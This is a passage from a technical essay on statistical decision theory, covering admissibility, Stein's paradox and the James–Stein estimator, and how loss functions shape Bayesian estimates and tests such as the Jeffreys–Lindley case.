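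*The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, gives a short proof in a footnote that no rule dominates the one that always reports 7405926. If θ is exactly 7405926, this constant rule has no error. A rule that dominated it would also need zero risk at that θ, so it would have to report 7405926 for essentially every sample that could occur there. With normal data, the same samples could occur at any other θ, so the second rule would be essentially the same constant and could not dominate the first.

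Spanos concludes that admissibility is useless as a minimum requirement because "the worst possible estimator" satisfies it. He is right that the requirement is very weak, and the inspector in section three who always reports 0.12 is a similar case. But he wrongly blames the words "for all θ". A rule is admissible if, for every rival with a different risk function, there is *some* θ at which the rule has lower risk, so the constant estimator qualifies by having lower risk at a single θ.

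Criteria that require something of an estimator at every θ do exclude constant estimates. A constant estimate of the mean has an infinite maximum risk, compared with 1/n for the sample mean, so a minimax statistician would never use it. Always reporting a fault rate of 0.12 has a maximum risk of 0.77, compared with 0.01 for the observed proportion. Requiring unbiasedness also excludes both constants, since each is biased at every θ except the one equal to it.

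Judging estimators only at the true value would make the problem worse. If θ* happened to be 7405926, the constant estimator 7405926 would have zero mean squared error at θ*, and would be unbiased and consistent there, because it would always equal θ*. It is reasonable to reply that θ* is almost certainly some other number, but that reply either brings in a prior or asks how the constant would perform if θ* were different, and "for all θ" expresses the second question. Spanos refers to an estimator's "generic capacity" to find θ*. If "generic" means "whatever θ* is", his criterion contains the quantifier he objects to.

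### Consistency or admissibility?

Requiring consistency rules out a constant estimator. Spanos reasons that an estimator that doesn't converge to θ* with unlimited data is irrelevant to learning about θ*. But consistency sets no condition on any sample of finite size. An estimator that equals 7405926 for samples of up to a billion observations, and the sample mean for larger ones, is consistent.

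Vassend and colleagues reply to Spanos that all real samples are finite, and that with finite data no estimator is likely to hit the true value exactly. They think it is reasonable to prefer the estimator with the lower expected error, even if it is biased. Measuring the error requires a loss function, and they accept that the choice of one is partly arbitrary, but they don't see this as a reason to do without one. They also think the principle that a dominating estimator is better is reasonable for people who care about their error with the data they have, but less so for people who care mainly about the limit as the sample size grows.

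Besides consistency, Spanos requires *full efficiency*, which means that the variance is as low as the model allows for an unbiased estimator. This rules out the trick with a billion observations. But an unbiased estimator's variance is its risk under squared-error loss, so a decision theorist using that loss would rank unbiased estimators the same way. Spanos replies that the squared distance comes from the likelihood of the normal model, not from anyone's losses.

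The two minimum requirements, consistency and admissibility, exclude different estimators. The average of the first and last measurements has a mean squared error of 1/2 however many measurements there are, so it is inconsistent. It is also inadmissible when n is more than 2, because the sample mean has lower risk at every θ. The sample median is consistent but inadmissible under squared error, because for normal data its variance in large samples is about 57% higher than the mean's. Spanos counts this against admissibility, which excludes a "potentially good" estimator but allows a constant. His own requirement of full efficiency also excludes the median.

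He also states that the median would be the best estimator if the loss were the absolute error, |estimate − θ|, and Vassend and colleagues make the same claim. This is wrong for normal data. With 25 measurements, the average absolute error is about 0.16 for the mean and 0.20 for the median. The median does better when extreme measurements are more common than in a normal distribution, as in the Laplace distribution, where the median is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

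The slip doesn't affect the point that admissibility is relative to a loss function. Erich Lehmann, a leading decision theorist whom Spanos quotes, warned that an arbitrary choice such as squared error can badly mislead people who are comparing procedures. In *More on deconstructing Larry Wasserman*, Spanos (2012) goes further and says that one can always "concoct a loss function" that makes a poor procedure look optimal. He is right, since every rule would be admissible if every action had zero loss. This is a reason to ask for a defence of the loss function, especially in the case of a theorem that Charles Stein published in 1956.

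### Stein's paradox

Suppose a factory has ten machines, and each deviates from its proper setting by an unknown amount θᵢ. An engineer measures each deviation once. The measurements Xᵢ are independent and normally distributed around the true deviations with variance 1. The obvious estimate of each deviation is its measurement, which has a risk of 1 under squared error. If the loss is the sum of the ten squared errors, the risk is 10 whatever the deviations are.

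For one machine, or for two, reporting the measurements is admissible. Stein proved that for three or more it is not. According to *A new perspective on dominating* (2025), he showed that multiplying all the measurements by 1 − b/(a + ‖X‖²) gives a lower risk at every θ if a is large enough and b small enough. Here ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared measurements. In 1961 Willard James and Stein found an explicit choice for p means, a = 0 and b = p − 2, which gives the *James–Stein estimator*:

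d(X) = (1 − (p − 2)/‖X‖²) X.

For three measurements of 1, 2 and 3, ‖X‖² is 14 and the multiplier is 13/14, so the estimates are 0.93, 1.86 and 2.79. The machines need not have anything in common. Wasserman (2013), in *Stein's Paradox*, uses the example of estimating the mass of the moon, the price of coffee and the temperature in Rome. If the measurement errors are normal with the same known variance, pulling all three estimates towards zero lowers the expected total error.

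Part of the explanation is that measurement error makes ‖X‖², the sum of the squared measurements, too large on average. Its expected value is ‖θ‖² + p, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared true means. If the engineer knew ‖θ‖² and had to multiply all the measurements by one fixed number, the best number would be ‖θ‖²/(‖θ‖² + p), which is less than 1. This equals 1 − p/(‖θ‖² + p), and replacing ‖θ‖² + p with ‖X‖² gives 1 − p/‖X‖², which is nearly the James–Stein multiplier.

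This does not explain why there must be at least three means. Perlman and Chaudhuri (2012) show that for any fixed target point, even with a single mean, the measurements are more likely than not to lie where some movement towards the target would bring them closer to the truth. But the same data must also be used to estimate how far to move, and with one or two means they don't provide enough information to do this safely at every θ.

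The risk calculation shows where the number three comes from. For the multiplier 1 − b/‖X‖², expanding the squared error gives

R = p − 2b E[Σ(Xᵢ − θᵢ)Xᵢ/‖X‖²] + b² E[1/‖X‖²].

A result now known as *Stein's lemma* simplifies the middle term. For a normal measurement with variance 1, the average of (Xᵢ − θᵢ)g(X) equals the average of the derivative of g with respect to Xᵢ. Here g is Xᵢ/‖X‖², whose derivative is 1/‖X‖² − 2Xᵢ²/‖X‖⁴. Adding these up over the p means gives (p − 2)/‖X‖², so

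R = p − [2b(p − 2) − b²] E[1/‖X‖²].

The bracket is positive when b lies between 0 and 2(p − 2), and largest at b = p − 2. With one or two means, no positive b makes it positive. Other proofs show that no other kind of estimator succeeds in those cases either. Lawrence Brown connected this to the fact that random walks are certain to return to their starting point in one or two dimensions but not in three.

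With b = p − 2, the risk is p − (p − 2)² E[1/‖X‖²]. If all the means are zero, E[1/‖X‖²] is 1/(p − 2) and the risk is 2, however many means there are. For the ten machines, the risk is therefore 2 instead of 10 if every machine is properly set. The risk rises towards 10 as the deviations grow but never reaches it. Reporting the measurements is therefore inadmissible, but Wasserman points out that it is still minimax, since no estimator has a largest risk below 10.

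The formula can also be derived from a Bayesian argument. With a normal prior centred on zero with variance τ², the Bayes rule from section three multiplies each measurement by 1 − 1/(1 + τ²). If τ² is unknown, (p − 2)/‖X‖² is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + τ²). *The Bayesian Way* (2025) argues that the close resemblance between the formula and the Bayes rule justifies Bayesian procedures even by frequentist standards. Wasserman finds the Bayesian explanation helpful but a little misleading, because it suggests that the means must be similar. The risk formula holds even if they are not, though the gain is small unless the means are close to the point the estimator shrinks them towards.

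### One estimate can get worse

The theorem concerns the sum of the errors. Suppose nine of the machines are properly set and the tenth deviates by 4. The James–Stein multiplier is then usually around 0.7, so the engineer will typically report a deviation of about 2.8 for the tenth machine. The expected squared errors are:

| | Reporting the measurement | James–Stein |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine machines at 0 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
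| The machine at 4 | 1.00 | 2.90 |
| Sum for all ten | 10.00 | 7.17 |

The total falls by 28%, but the expected error for the tenth machine nearly triples. The engineer can't leave that machine out without knowing beforehand which one it is.

*Weak versus strong dominance of shrinkage estimators* compares estimators by a matrix of mean squared errors, whose diagonal sums to the usual risk. A stricter form of dominance requires an estimator to be at least as good for each mean and for every weighted sum of the means. By that standard the James–Stein estimator doesn't dominate the measurements, as the tenth machine shows.

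Spanos doesn't consider Stein's result a paradox. He sees nothing wrong with the usual estimates and blames the definition of "better". The James–Stein estimator biases each estimate to lower the total error, which he says "flouts the primary objective" of finding θ*. He again attributes the mistake to evaluating the total error over all θ.

The James–Stein estimator has a lower expected total error at every θ, including the true θ*. The result therefore still holds if a frequentist drops "for all θ" and computes the mean squared error only at the true values, as Spanos recommends. His objection has force only against adding up the errors, not against the quantifier.

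On that point he is close to the standard reading, that the summed loss is appropriate only if the sum is what matters. If the factory bears the cost of all ten machines, and each cost is proportional to the squared error, it should use the James–Stein estimator and accept a poor estimate for one machine. If each machine serves a different customer, the tenth customer has no reason to accept almost three times the expected error to reduce the error for the other nine. Vassend and colleagues describe two people with the same data, one who wants to minimise the total error and one who cares about each problem for its own sake. They conclude that the two should report different estimates, and that the choice between these aims is pragmatic.

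Spanos also calls the comparison futile because, with one measurement for each mean, neither estimator is consistent. He then extends the example to n measurements of each. But the formula he prints for the James–Stein estimator in this case is not consistent, because it subtracts the same amount however large n is. It should use the variance of an average, 1/n. The multiplier then becomes 1 − (p − 2)/(n‖X̄‖²), where X̄ stands for the p averages, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The corrected estimator is consistent, so it meets Spanos's minimum requirement, and it still has a lower expected total error than the averages for every n.

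The remaining objection to the James–Stein estimator is that it is biased, but Fisher's method of maximum likelihood often produces biased estimates too. For the variance of a normal distribution, it divides the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean by n, which gives an estimate that is too low on average. A frequentist who accepts that estimate needs a reason other than bias to reject the James–Stein estimator.

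### When should errors be added together?

Reducing the total error sometimes improves most of the individual estimates too. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris made the paradox famous with a baseball example in their Scientific American article *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977). As Vassend and colleagues retell it, they took the batting averages of 18 major-league players after 45 times at bat and pulled them towards the group's average of 0.265. Overall, the adjusted figures predicted the players' end-of-season results better than their own early averages did. Pulling estimates towards the group's average requires at least four means instead of three. It works well here because professional players have fairly similar abilities, so almost every individual estimate can be expected to improve. The exceptions are the estimates for outstanding players, which the method pulls down too far. Efron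 and Morris also devised compromise estimators, which limit how much worse any single estimate can get but reduce the total error by less.

The result is harder to accept when the quantities are unrelated. Efron and Morris added the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the baseball problem. If the sample share is 40%, the average of all 19 figures is about 27%, so the method moves the estimate below 40%. If the share of domestic cars is recorded instead, the sample share is 60%, and the method lowers that estimate too. The two estimates then add up to less than 100%, so they can't both be right, although the method lowers the expected total error under either coding. Vassend and colleagues consider this the real paradox. An admissible estimate of the whole set requires giving up the reasonable requirement that an estimate should not depend on how the data are coded.

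According to Vassend and colleagues, Perlman and Chaudhuri found that picking the target at random from a region around the data can give worse estimates than using no target, because the target then changes from sample to sample and adds to the variance.

A Bayesian who regards the quantities as independent will not combine them, even to minimise the total error. Vassend and colleagues show that the posterior expected total loss is then a sum of terms, one for each quantity, so the Bayesian can minimise each term separately. The estimate of the moon's mass may move towards values that its prior makes plausible, but the price of coffee does not affect it. Vassend and colleagues see a conflict between Stein's result and the view that probabilities are rational degrees of belief. The conflict is weaker than it looks, because a Bayes rule with a proper prior for each quantity is usually admissible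 without combining the quantities, although at some values of θ its risk is no lower than that of the measurements.

### How much depends on being admissible?

The James–Stein estimator is itself inadmissible. When ‖X‖² is less than p − 2, its multiplier is negative. If the squares of the ten measurements add up to 4, the multiplier is −1, and the engineer reports every deviation with the opposite sign from its measurement. When all ten machines are properly set, the multiplier is negative 37% of the time. Replacing negative multipliers with zero gives the *positive-part* estimator. Alvin Baranchik showed in 1964 that it dominates the original. When all ten deviations are zero, it reduces the risk from 2 to about 1.26.

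Spanos wrongly states that the positive-part estimator is admissible. Shao and Strawderman (1994), in *Improving on the James-Stein Positive-Part Estimator*, note that Brown's 1971 results imply that it is inadmissible, as people had assumed much earlier. An admissible estimator in this problem has to vary smoothly with the data, and the positive-part estimator has a kink where its multiplier reaches zero. Shao and Strawderman were the first to construct estimators that dominate it. The mistake doesn't damage Spanos's argument. If anything, the history supports him, since statisticians kept using a good estimator for decades after they knew that a better one must exist. Vassend and colleagues defend this practice. For five or more means, admissible estimators that dominate the measurements have been available since 1971, but the James–Stein estimator is simpler and its risk is close to that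 of the known estimators that dominate it.

Whether reporting the measurements is admissible also depends on the loss. *Examples of Berger's Phenomenon in the Estimation of Independent Normal Means* (1980) weights the squared errors by functions of the true means. If the weight is exp(rθᵢ) for any nonzero r, reporting the measurements is inadmissible even with two means. If the weight is (1 + θᵢ²)^(r/2), so that a positive r makes errors about large means count for more, the number of means needed for inadmissibility rises with r. With r = 0.5, reporting the measurements is admissible for two means and inadmissible for four or more, and with r = 1 it is admissible for any number of means. Still, Vassend and colleagues cite work by Brown that extends the paradox beyond squared error to a very large range of loss functions and distributions.

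Stein's paradox requires infinitely many possible samples, as Gutmann showed in the 1982 paper *Stein's paradox is impossible in problems with finite sample space*. A manufacturer who draws 25 items from each of three batches can't improve on the three observed proportions at every combination of fault rates, even if the loss is the sum of the squared errors. The number of hits in 45 times at bat also has finitely many possible values, so Stein's theorem applies to the baseball players only through a normal approximation.

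A commenter on Wasserman's post gives an example of how little admissibility can mean in practice. Multiplying every measurement by a fixed number slightly below 1 is a Bayes rule for a proper prior with a very large variance, and it is admissible. With ten means and a multiplier of 0.999, this rule gives almost the same estimates as using the measurements themselves, which is inadmissible. When all the means are zero, the admissible rule has a risk of 9.98, while the James–Stein estimator, also inadmissible, has a risk of 2. The admissible rule has lower risk than James–Stein only when ‖θ‖, the distance of the ten means from zero, is between about 63 and 126, and then by at most about 0.004.

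## What does a posterior leave undecided without a loss function?

Spanos criticises Bayesians as well as decision theorists. He argues that a posterior gives "a probabilistic ranking" of the parameter values but does not determine which estimate, interval or verdict is best. He concludes that Bayesians need decision theory to make that choice.

Bayesians can accept much of this. Draper (2016), in *Some Home Truths About Hypothesis and Significance Testing*, says that inference needs only a prior and a sampling distribution, while a decision also needs a set of possible actions and a utility function, which is a loss function with the sign reversed. The dispute is about whether someone who reports an estimate or tests a hypothesis has already made a decision.

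### Four estimates from one posterior

After 3 faults in 25 items, the uniform prior leads to the posterior Beta(4, 23). The best single estimate *a* of the fault rate θ depends on the loss:

| Loss | Best estimate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Posterior mean | 0.148 |
| Absolute error | Posterior median | 0.139 |
| 0 if *a* is within a tiny distance of θ, otherwise 1 | Posterior mode | 0.120 |
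| Absolute error, tripled if *a* is too low | 75th percentile | 0.189 |

For squared error, the posterior expected loss is

E[(θ − a)²] = Var(θ) + (E[θ] − a)².

The variance does not depend on *a*, and the second term is zero when *a* is the posterior mean.

For absolute error, suppose the inspector raises the estimate *a* by a tiny amount ε. The error grows by ε if θ is below *a* and shrinks by ε if θ is above it, so the expected loss changes by ε[P(θ < a) − P(θ > a)]. Raising the estimate therefore helps as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, and the best estimate is the median. If the loss is three times as large for underestimates, the change is ε[P(θ < a) − 3P(θ > a)], and the best estimate is the point with three quarters of the probability below it. Under the third loss in the table, the best estimate is the one whose narrow window contains the most probability.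 As the window shrinks, this estimate approaches the peak of the posterior.

The differences can matter when the manufacturer in section two sets aside money for refunds, which it expects to total $100,000 × θ if it ships the batch. If each dollar it is short costs three times as much as each dollar left idle, the manufacturer should set aside about $18,900. A reserve of $12,000, based on the mode, would have a 62% probability of being too small.

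Intervals raise the same problem, because many ranges contain 95% of the posterior probability. Bernardo (2010), in *Integrated Objective Bayesian Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, proposes including the values with the lowest posterior expected loss. For the narrow 0-or-1 loss, these are the values with the highest posterior density, from 0.032 to 0.280. For squared error, they are the values closest to the posterior mean, from 0.022 to 0.274. The interval in section one, which leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, runs from 0.044 to 0.302.

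With more data, most of these differences disappear. After 300 faults in 2,500 items, the mean, median and mode all round to 0.120, and the 75th percentile is only 0.125.

### The ranking depends on the scale

For a continuous parameter, the ranking of values by posterior density changes with the scale, so choosing the top-ranked value, the mode, does not remove the need for a loss function. Many statisticians express a proportion as log-odds, ln[θ/(1 − θ)]. Converting the posterior density to this scale means multiplying it by θ(1 − θ), the rate at which θ changes with the log-odds. The density is then proportional to θ⁴(1 − θ)²³ instead of θ³(1 − θ)²², and it peaks at a fault rate of 4/27, or about 0.148, instead of 0.12. A fault rate of 0.10 has a higher density than 0.15 on the original scale but a lower density on the log-odds scale.

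The mean also depends on the scale. *Weak convergence of Bayes estimators under general loss functions* (2025) points out that under squared error, transforming the best estimate of a parameter usually doesn't give the best estimate of the transformed parameter. The posterior mean of the log-odds is −1.86, which corresponds to a fault rate of 0.135, while the posterior mean of the fault rate itself is 0.148. The median corresponds to a fault rate of 0.139 on both scales, because half of the probability lies below it on either one.

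The probability of a range doesn't depend on the scale either. The posterior gives a probability of 0.74 to fault rates above 0.1 and to the corresponding log-odds. The manufacturer still needs a loss function to turn this probability into a verdict. If both mistakes carry the same loss, it should conclude that the rate is above 0.1. If the loss from wrongly condemning a batch is more than 2.9 times the loss from wrongly passing one, it should conclude that the rate isn't above 0.1.

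### The Jeffreys–Lindley case

More data make the choice of loss less important in estimation, but they can widen the disagreement between frequentist and Bayesian tests of an exact value. Harold Jeffreys described this problem in 1939, and the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957.

Suppose a scientist has 10,000 measurements, each normally distributed with mean θ and variance 1, and their average is 0.0196. The standard error is 0.01, so the average is z = 1.96 standard errors from zero. The p-value for the null hypothesis θ = 0 is 0.05, which is just low enough to reject it by convention.

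A Bayesian who takes the null hypothesis seriously gives it a prior probability of, say, 1/2, and spreads the other half over the alternatives with a standard normal distribution. The *Bayes factor* is the probability density of the data under the null hypothesis divided by their density under the alternative, averaged over its prior. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys–Lindley's paradox*, gives it for this model as

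B = √(1 + n) × exp(−nz²/[2(1 + n)]).

Here this equals 100.005 × 0.1465, so the data favour the null hypothesis by about 14.7 to 1, and its posterior probability is 0.94.

This happens because the alternative spreads probability over a wide range of averages. If θ is zero, an average of 0.0196 is somewhat unlikely, but its probability density is still 5.8, because nearly all averages fall within 0.03 of zero. Under the alternative, the average could easily be 0.5 or −1, and the density at 0.0196 is only 0.4. If z stays at 1.96, the Bayes factor grows with the sample size, from 0.8 with 25 measurements to 1.5 with 100 and about 146 with a million.

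This Bayesian might still reject the null hypothesis. Suppose wrongly rejecting it has a loss of 1 and wrongly accepting it has a loss of c. Rejecting then has an expected loss of 14.7/15.7, and accepting has an expected loss of c/15.7, so the Bayesian rejects if c is above 14.7. The usual practice of choosing whichever hypothesis the Bayes factor favours amounts to setting c at 1. With a million measurements, c would have to exceed 146. A scientist who always rejects at 1.96 standard errors therefore acts like a Bayesian who assigns a greater loss to missing an effect as the sample grows. That is hard to defend, since an effect of 1.96 standard errors is small in a large sample.

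### Robert's and Spanos's readings

Robert doesn't see a paradox. The p-value is a probability over samples with θ fixed at zero, while the Bayes factor compares two hypotheses given the observed sample, so they need not agree. He also objects to holding z at 1.96 while n grows. In real data, z keeps varying around zero if θ is zero. If θ is not zero, z grows without limit and the Bayes factor eventually favours the alternative.

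Robert treats the case mainly as a warning about vague priors. The same formula applies to a single measurement if n is the ratio of the prior variance under the alternative to the variance of the measurement. As this prior spreads out, the Bayes factor in favour of the null grows without limit, whatever the data. In the example with 10,000 measurements, reducing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 lowers the Bayes factor from 14.7 to 1.5, and reducing it to 0.02 makes the data favour the alternative by about 2 to 1. So the scientist has to say which effect sizes are plausible before the Bayes factor means much.

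Robert believes that people test hypotheses to decide what to do next, so the threshold for accepting or rejecting a hypothesis should be based on the consequences of a wrong answer.

Spanos draws a different lesson in a 2013 paper that Robert criticises. Spanos argues that using the Bayes factor leads to a "fallacy of acceptance", in which a lack of evidence against the null hypothesis is treated as evidence for it. He accepts that a low p-value from a huge sample may reflect only a trivial effect. His remedy, developed with Mayo, is to ask how large an effect the data warrant. If θ were 0.0068, the average would be 0.0196 or less in 90% of samples. At a "severity" of 0.9, the data therefore warrant the claim that θ is above 0.0068, but not that it is above, say, 0.01. With 25 measurements and the same p-value, they would warrant the claim that θ is above 0.136.

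This is more informative than a bare rejection. But Spanos leaves subject experts to judge whether an effect of 0.0068 is large enough to matter, and Robert replies that this judgement is an implicit loss function. He has a good point, but the Bayes factor lacks the same judgement, since setting c at 1 treats a missed effect of 0.02 as being as serious as a missed effect of 2.

### Is the whole posterior the answer?

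Some Bayesians reply that they never promised a best estimate. O'Hagan says in his textbook, as quoted by Spanos, that the only way to answer what we now know about θ is to "present the entire posterior distribution". He regards estimates and intervals as summaries, which are good if they clearly convey the posterior's interesting features. Lindley similarly argued, in a comment published with Bernardo's 2010 paper, that inference "does not need a decision element" and can stop at a statement of one's probabilities.

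The same posterior can be used with any loss function. From Beta(4, 23), the manufacturer can calculate how much to set aside for refunds, and a customer with different costs can decide whether to accept the batch. If the inspector reported only the mean, 0.148, nobody could calculate the 75th percentile from it.

*Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves a formal version of this claim. For any decision problem, there is an equivalent problem in which a person only reports a probability distribution. A mechanism computes the best action for someone with those beliefs and pays the person what that action would have earned, so an honest report is always at least as good as any other. For example, with the manufacturer's losses from section two, the mechanism scraps the batch if the person reports Beta(4, 23).

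Those who give this reply concede that there is no best estimate without a loss function. Spanos presses O'Hagan on what makes a summary effective, and choosing one does require a judgement about how readers will use it. This matters little for a single fault rate, because the inspector can draw the whole posterior, but nobody can do that for fifty parameters. Lindley made a further concession when he asked what use inference is if it cannot guide action. He presumed that anyone who had to act on the data would use the losses from that action.

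The critique is also less specific to Bayesians than Spanos suggests. A sampling distribution does not determine which estimator to use either, until someone decides which errors matter. The three risk curves in section two come from the same model, and each estimator has the lowest risk at some fault rates.

Reporting the whole posterior doesn't resolve the Jeffreys–Lindley case either. The scientist who gave the null hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2 reports a 94% probability that θ is exactly zero. With a flat prior, the same data give a 97.5% probability that θ is positive. Both are complete posteriors, and readers can't choose between them without deciding whether zero deserves special treatment.

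### Reporting a distribution as a decision

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, treats reporting the whole posterior as a decision problem. He grants that scientists rarely have a clear idea of the utility of their results, so he makes the report itself the action. *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations* (2019) restates his framework, in which the experimenter observes the data, chooses a probability density for θ, and receives a score that depends on the density and the true θ.

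Under the *logarithmic score*, the experimenter receives log q(θ) for reporting the density q when the true value is θ. If p is the experimenter's actual posterior, then reporting q instead of p lowers the expected score by

∫ p(θ) log[p(θ)/q(θ)] dθ.

This quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is never negative and is zero only if q and p are the same distribution. The best report is therefore the posterior itself, a result that *Changes in Utility as Information* traces to Bernardo and, before him, to I. J. Good.

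The observer who watched the tea taster in section one ended with a probability of 0.79 that she had some skill. Reporting 0.79 gives an expected logarithmic score of −0.51. Reporting 0.95 lowers the expected score to −0.67, because the penalty is heavy if she was guessing, and reporting 0.5 lowers it to −0.69.

Some scores don't reward honest reports. Suppose the observer's score is the probability that the report gave to the true hypothesis. The expected score for reporting q is then 0.79q + 0.21(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, so the observer does best by claiming to be certain. Bernardo's argument requires a *strictly proper* score, which is one for which the honest report is always the unique best one.

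Even the advice to report the whole posterior now depends on a loss function, which is a considerable concession to Spanos. Requiring the score to be proper is a mild condition, because few people would want a score that rewards false certainty. But it comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a proper score is defined as one that makes honest reporting optimal.

The choice among proper scores also matters when an experimenter compares reports or plans a study. With the logarithmic score, the best experiment is the one with the highest expected gain in Shannon information. *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations* shows that another proper score leads to a different criterion, based on how sharply the likelihood responds to changes in θ. According to *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, almost any decision problem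 can be rewritten with a proper score. Requiring a score to be proper therefore excludes hardly any of the losses an experimenter might have.

### Losses taken from the model

A scientist who must report a single number but has no particular use in mind for it could derive the loss from the statistical model. Bernardo and Juárez (2003), in *Intrinsic Estimation*, treat pure estimation as a decision problem whose loss is the divergence between the assumed model and the estimated one. Robert had named such losses *intrinsic* in 1996. Sprenger (2012), in *The Renegade Subjectivist*, describes Bernardo's project as an attempt to remove the subjective elements from Bayesian inference while keeping its basis in decision theory.

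The idea is to measure the distance between two distributions for the data, instead of the distance between two numbers. For n items, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions with fault rates θ and θ₀ is

n{θ log(θ/θ₀) + (1 − θ) log[(1 − θ)/(1 − θ₀)]}.

This is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of θ over θ₀ when θ is true. Exchanging θ and θ₀ gives a different number, and Bernardo's *intrinsic discrepancy* is the smaller of the two. The squared error of an estimate of 0.12 is the same whether the true rate is 0.04 or 0.20. With 25 items, the intrinsic discrepancy is 0.99 if the true rate is 0.04 and 0.56 if it is 0.20, because 0.12 is easier to distinguish from 0.04 than from 0.20 using a sample.

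The data have the same distribution whether the parameter is expressed as a fault rate or as log-odds, so the estimate does not depend on the scale. Bernardo combines this loss with a *reference prior*, which he also derives from the model. For a proportion, the prior is Beta(½, ½), and the estimate after r faults in n items is approximately (r + ¼)/(n + ½), or 0.127 for the batch. With the uniform prior, the corresponding approximation gives 0.142. *Estimating the selection efficiency* (2009) recommends Bernardo's estimate as a summary of the posterior for a proportion, but still treats the posterior itself as the full solution.

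More than one loss function is independent of the scale, however. In the discussion of Bernardo's 2010 paper, Miguel Gómez-Villegas asked why one could not simply use one of the two divergences. Either would also be independent of the scale. With the posterior Beta(4, 23), averaging the divergence above over θ and minimising the average over θ₀ gives the posterior mean, 0.148. Exchanging θ and θ₀ in the formula gives 0.135, the fault rate that corresponds to the mean log-odds. *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (2021) compares intrinsic estimation with a predictive approach, which seeks the parameter value whose predictions are closest to those of the posterior as a whole. When the prediction is for the next item, that value is again 0.148.

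Independence from the scale may not be desirable. Luis Pericchi, another commentator, quoted a warning by George Box and George Tiao that insisting on it where it does not belong "serves only to guarantee inappropriate solutions". The manufacturer's refunds are proportional to the fault rate, not to its logarithm or log-odds, so the fault rate itself is the natural scale for this purpose.

Bernardo accepts that his results depend heavily on the loss and the prior. He offers the intrinsic loss for theoretical inference that is not tied to a specific problem. His approach also violates the likelihood principle, as Gómez-Villegas noted about the reference prior. Both the reference prior and the intrinsic loss depend on the sampling plan, as does the prior from Jeffreys's rule in section four.

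### Testing with an intrinsic loss

Bernardo also uses the intrinsic loss as a test, rejecting a parameter value if its posterior expected loss exceeds a threshold. He suggests log 10, log 100 or log 1000 as conventional choices. The test requires no special prior probability for the null hypothesis, so *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* calls it "immune to Lindley's paradox".

In the example with 10,000 measurements, the intrinsic loss from using zero in place of θ is nθ²/2. With a flat prior, its posterior expectation is (1 + z²)/2, which is 2.42, or about log 11. Bernardo considers an expected likelihood ratio of 11 weak evidence, just above the lowest of his three thresholds. A million measurements with the same z would give the same expected loss.

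Bernardo and Pericchi disagree about an experiment on extrasensory perception. A subject tried to influence a machine meant to generate zeros and ones with equal probability, and 52,263,471 of 104,490,000 results (50.018%) were ones, which gives a p-value of 0.0003. Bernardo's expected likelihood ratio against exactly 50% is over 1,000, so he rejects that value, though he suspects a slight bias in the machine rather than psychic powers. Pericchi uses the same reference prior for the alternative and finds a Bayes factor of 18.7 to 1 in favour of exactly 50%.

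Pericchi adds that Bernardo's test is inconsistent when the null hypothesis is true. In the normal example, z then has a standard normal distribution, so (1 + z²)/2 exceeds log 100 in about 0.4% of samples, however large n is. Subhashis Ghosal, also in the discussion, expected the threshold to grow with n.

The intrinsic loss is proportional to the sample size n, so it measures how easily a sample of that size could reveal a difference, not how much the difference matters. With a hundred million trials, even a bias of 0.018 percentage points is easy to detect. Someone who wants to know whether the machine is exactly fair might accept Bernardo's verdict, but a casino that wants to know whether it is fair enough needs a loss measured in money. Bernardo says that the threshold should depend on the context, so his test still needs a judgement from outside the model.

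### Losses taken from the prior

Evans and Jang (2024), in *Relative belief inferences from decision theory*, object that an ordinary loss function, unlike a model or a prior, cannot be checked against the data. Their approach starts by defining evidence through the *relative belief ratio*, which is a parameter value's posterior probability, or density, divided by its prior one. A ratio above 1 means that the data have made the value more credible, and the best estimate is the value with the highest ratio.

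By Bayes's theorem, this ratio is f(x; θ)/m(x), where m(x) is the same for every θ, so the estimate of θ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, whatever the prior. For the batch, the estimate is 3/25, or 0.12. It doesn't depend on the scale.

Evans and Jang then derive the same estimate from a loss function. When θ has finitely many possible values, the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1/π(θ) for a wrong one, where θ is the true value, so an error has a larger loss when the true value had a lower prior probability. The posterior expected loss of answering *a* is the sum of π(θ | x)/π(θ) over every θ other than *a*, which is smallest when *a* is the value with the largest ratio. Dividing by π(θ) cancels the prior's contribution to the posterior. For a continuous parameter, the estimate is instead a limit of Bayes rules.

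One of their examples is a medical test that is positive for 80% of people with a disease and 5% of those without it, in a population where 1% have the disease. After a positive result, the probability of disease is only 14%, so under a 0-or-1 loss the doctor should declare every patient healthy, whatever the result. That minimises the total number of errors but misses every case. Under the prior-based loss, the loss from a missed case is 99 times the loss from a false alarm, so the doctor follows the test and misdiagnoses 20% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. This is sensible, but only because missing a rare disease is often much worse than a false alarm. If the rare condition were harmless and its treatment dangerous, the same formula would still assign the larger loss to missing it.

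An estimate that ignores the prior can also be implausible under the posterior. The inspector who expected a fault rate of about 2% has the posterior Beta(5, 120) after finding three faults. The relative belief estimate is still 0.12, although this posterior gives a probability of only 0.05% to rates of 0.12 or higher. Evans and Jang recommend checking first whether the prior conflicts with the data. It arguably does here, because it gave three or more faults a probability of under 3%. If the inspector keeps the prior, though, 0.12 does not represent the inspector's beliefs well, and a manufacturer who trusted the inspector should not base its refund reserve on it.

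Evans and Jang say that the loss is "not essential" to justify their approach, which rests on their definition of evidence. They present the link to decision theory as a satisfying extra. They also accept that practical losses can override the evidence, as when a drug works but its cost and side effects are too great to justify using it.

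## Can the loss be kept apart from the prior and the posterior?

Bayesians usually work out the posterior before considering the losses from possible errors. This is why O'Hagan and Lindley could say that inference ends with the posterior, and why a manufacturer can apply its own losses to an inspector's posterior. But a person's choices depend on the prior and the loss only through their product, so an observer can't recover the prior from the choices. Some newer methods also put a loss function in the updating formula, which makes the posterior depend on that function.

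### Moving a weight between the loss and the prior

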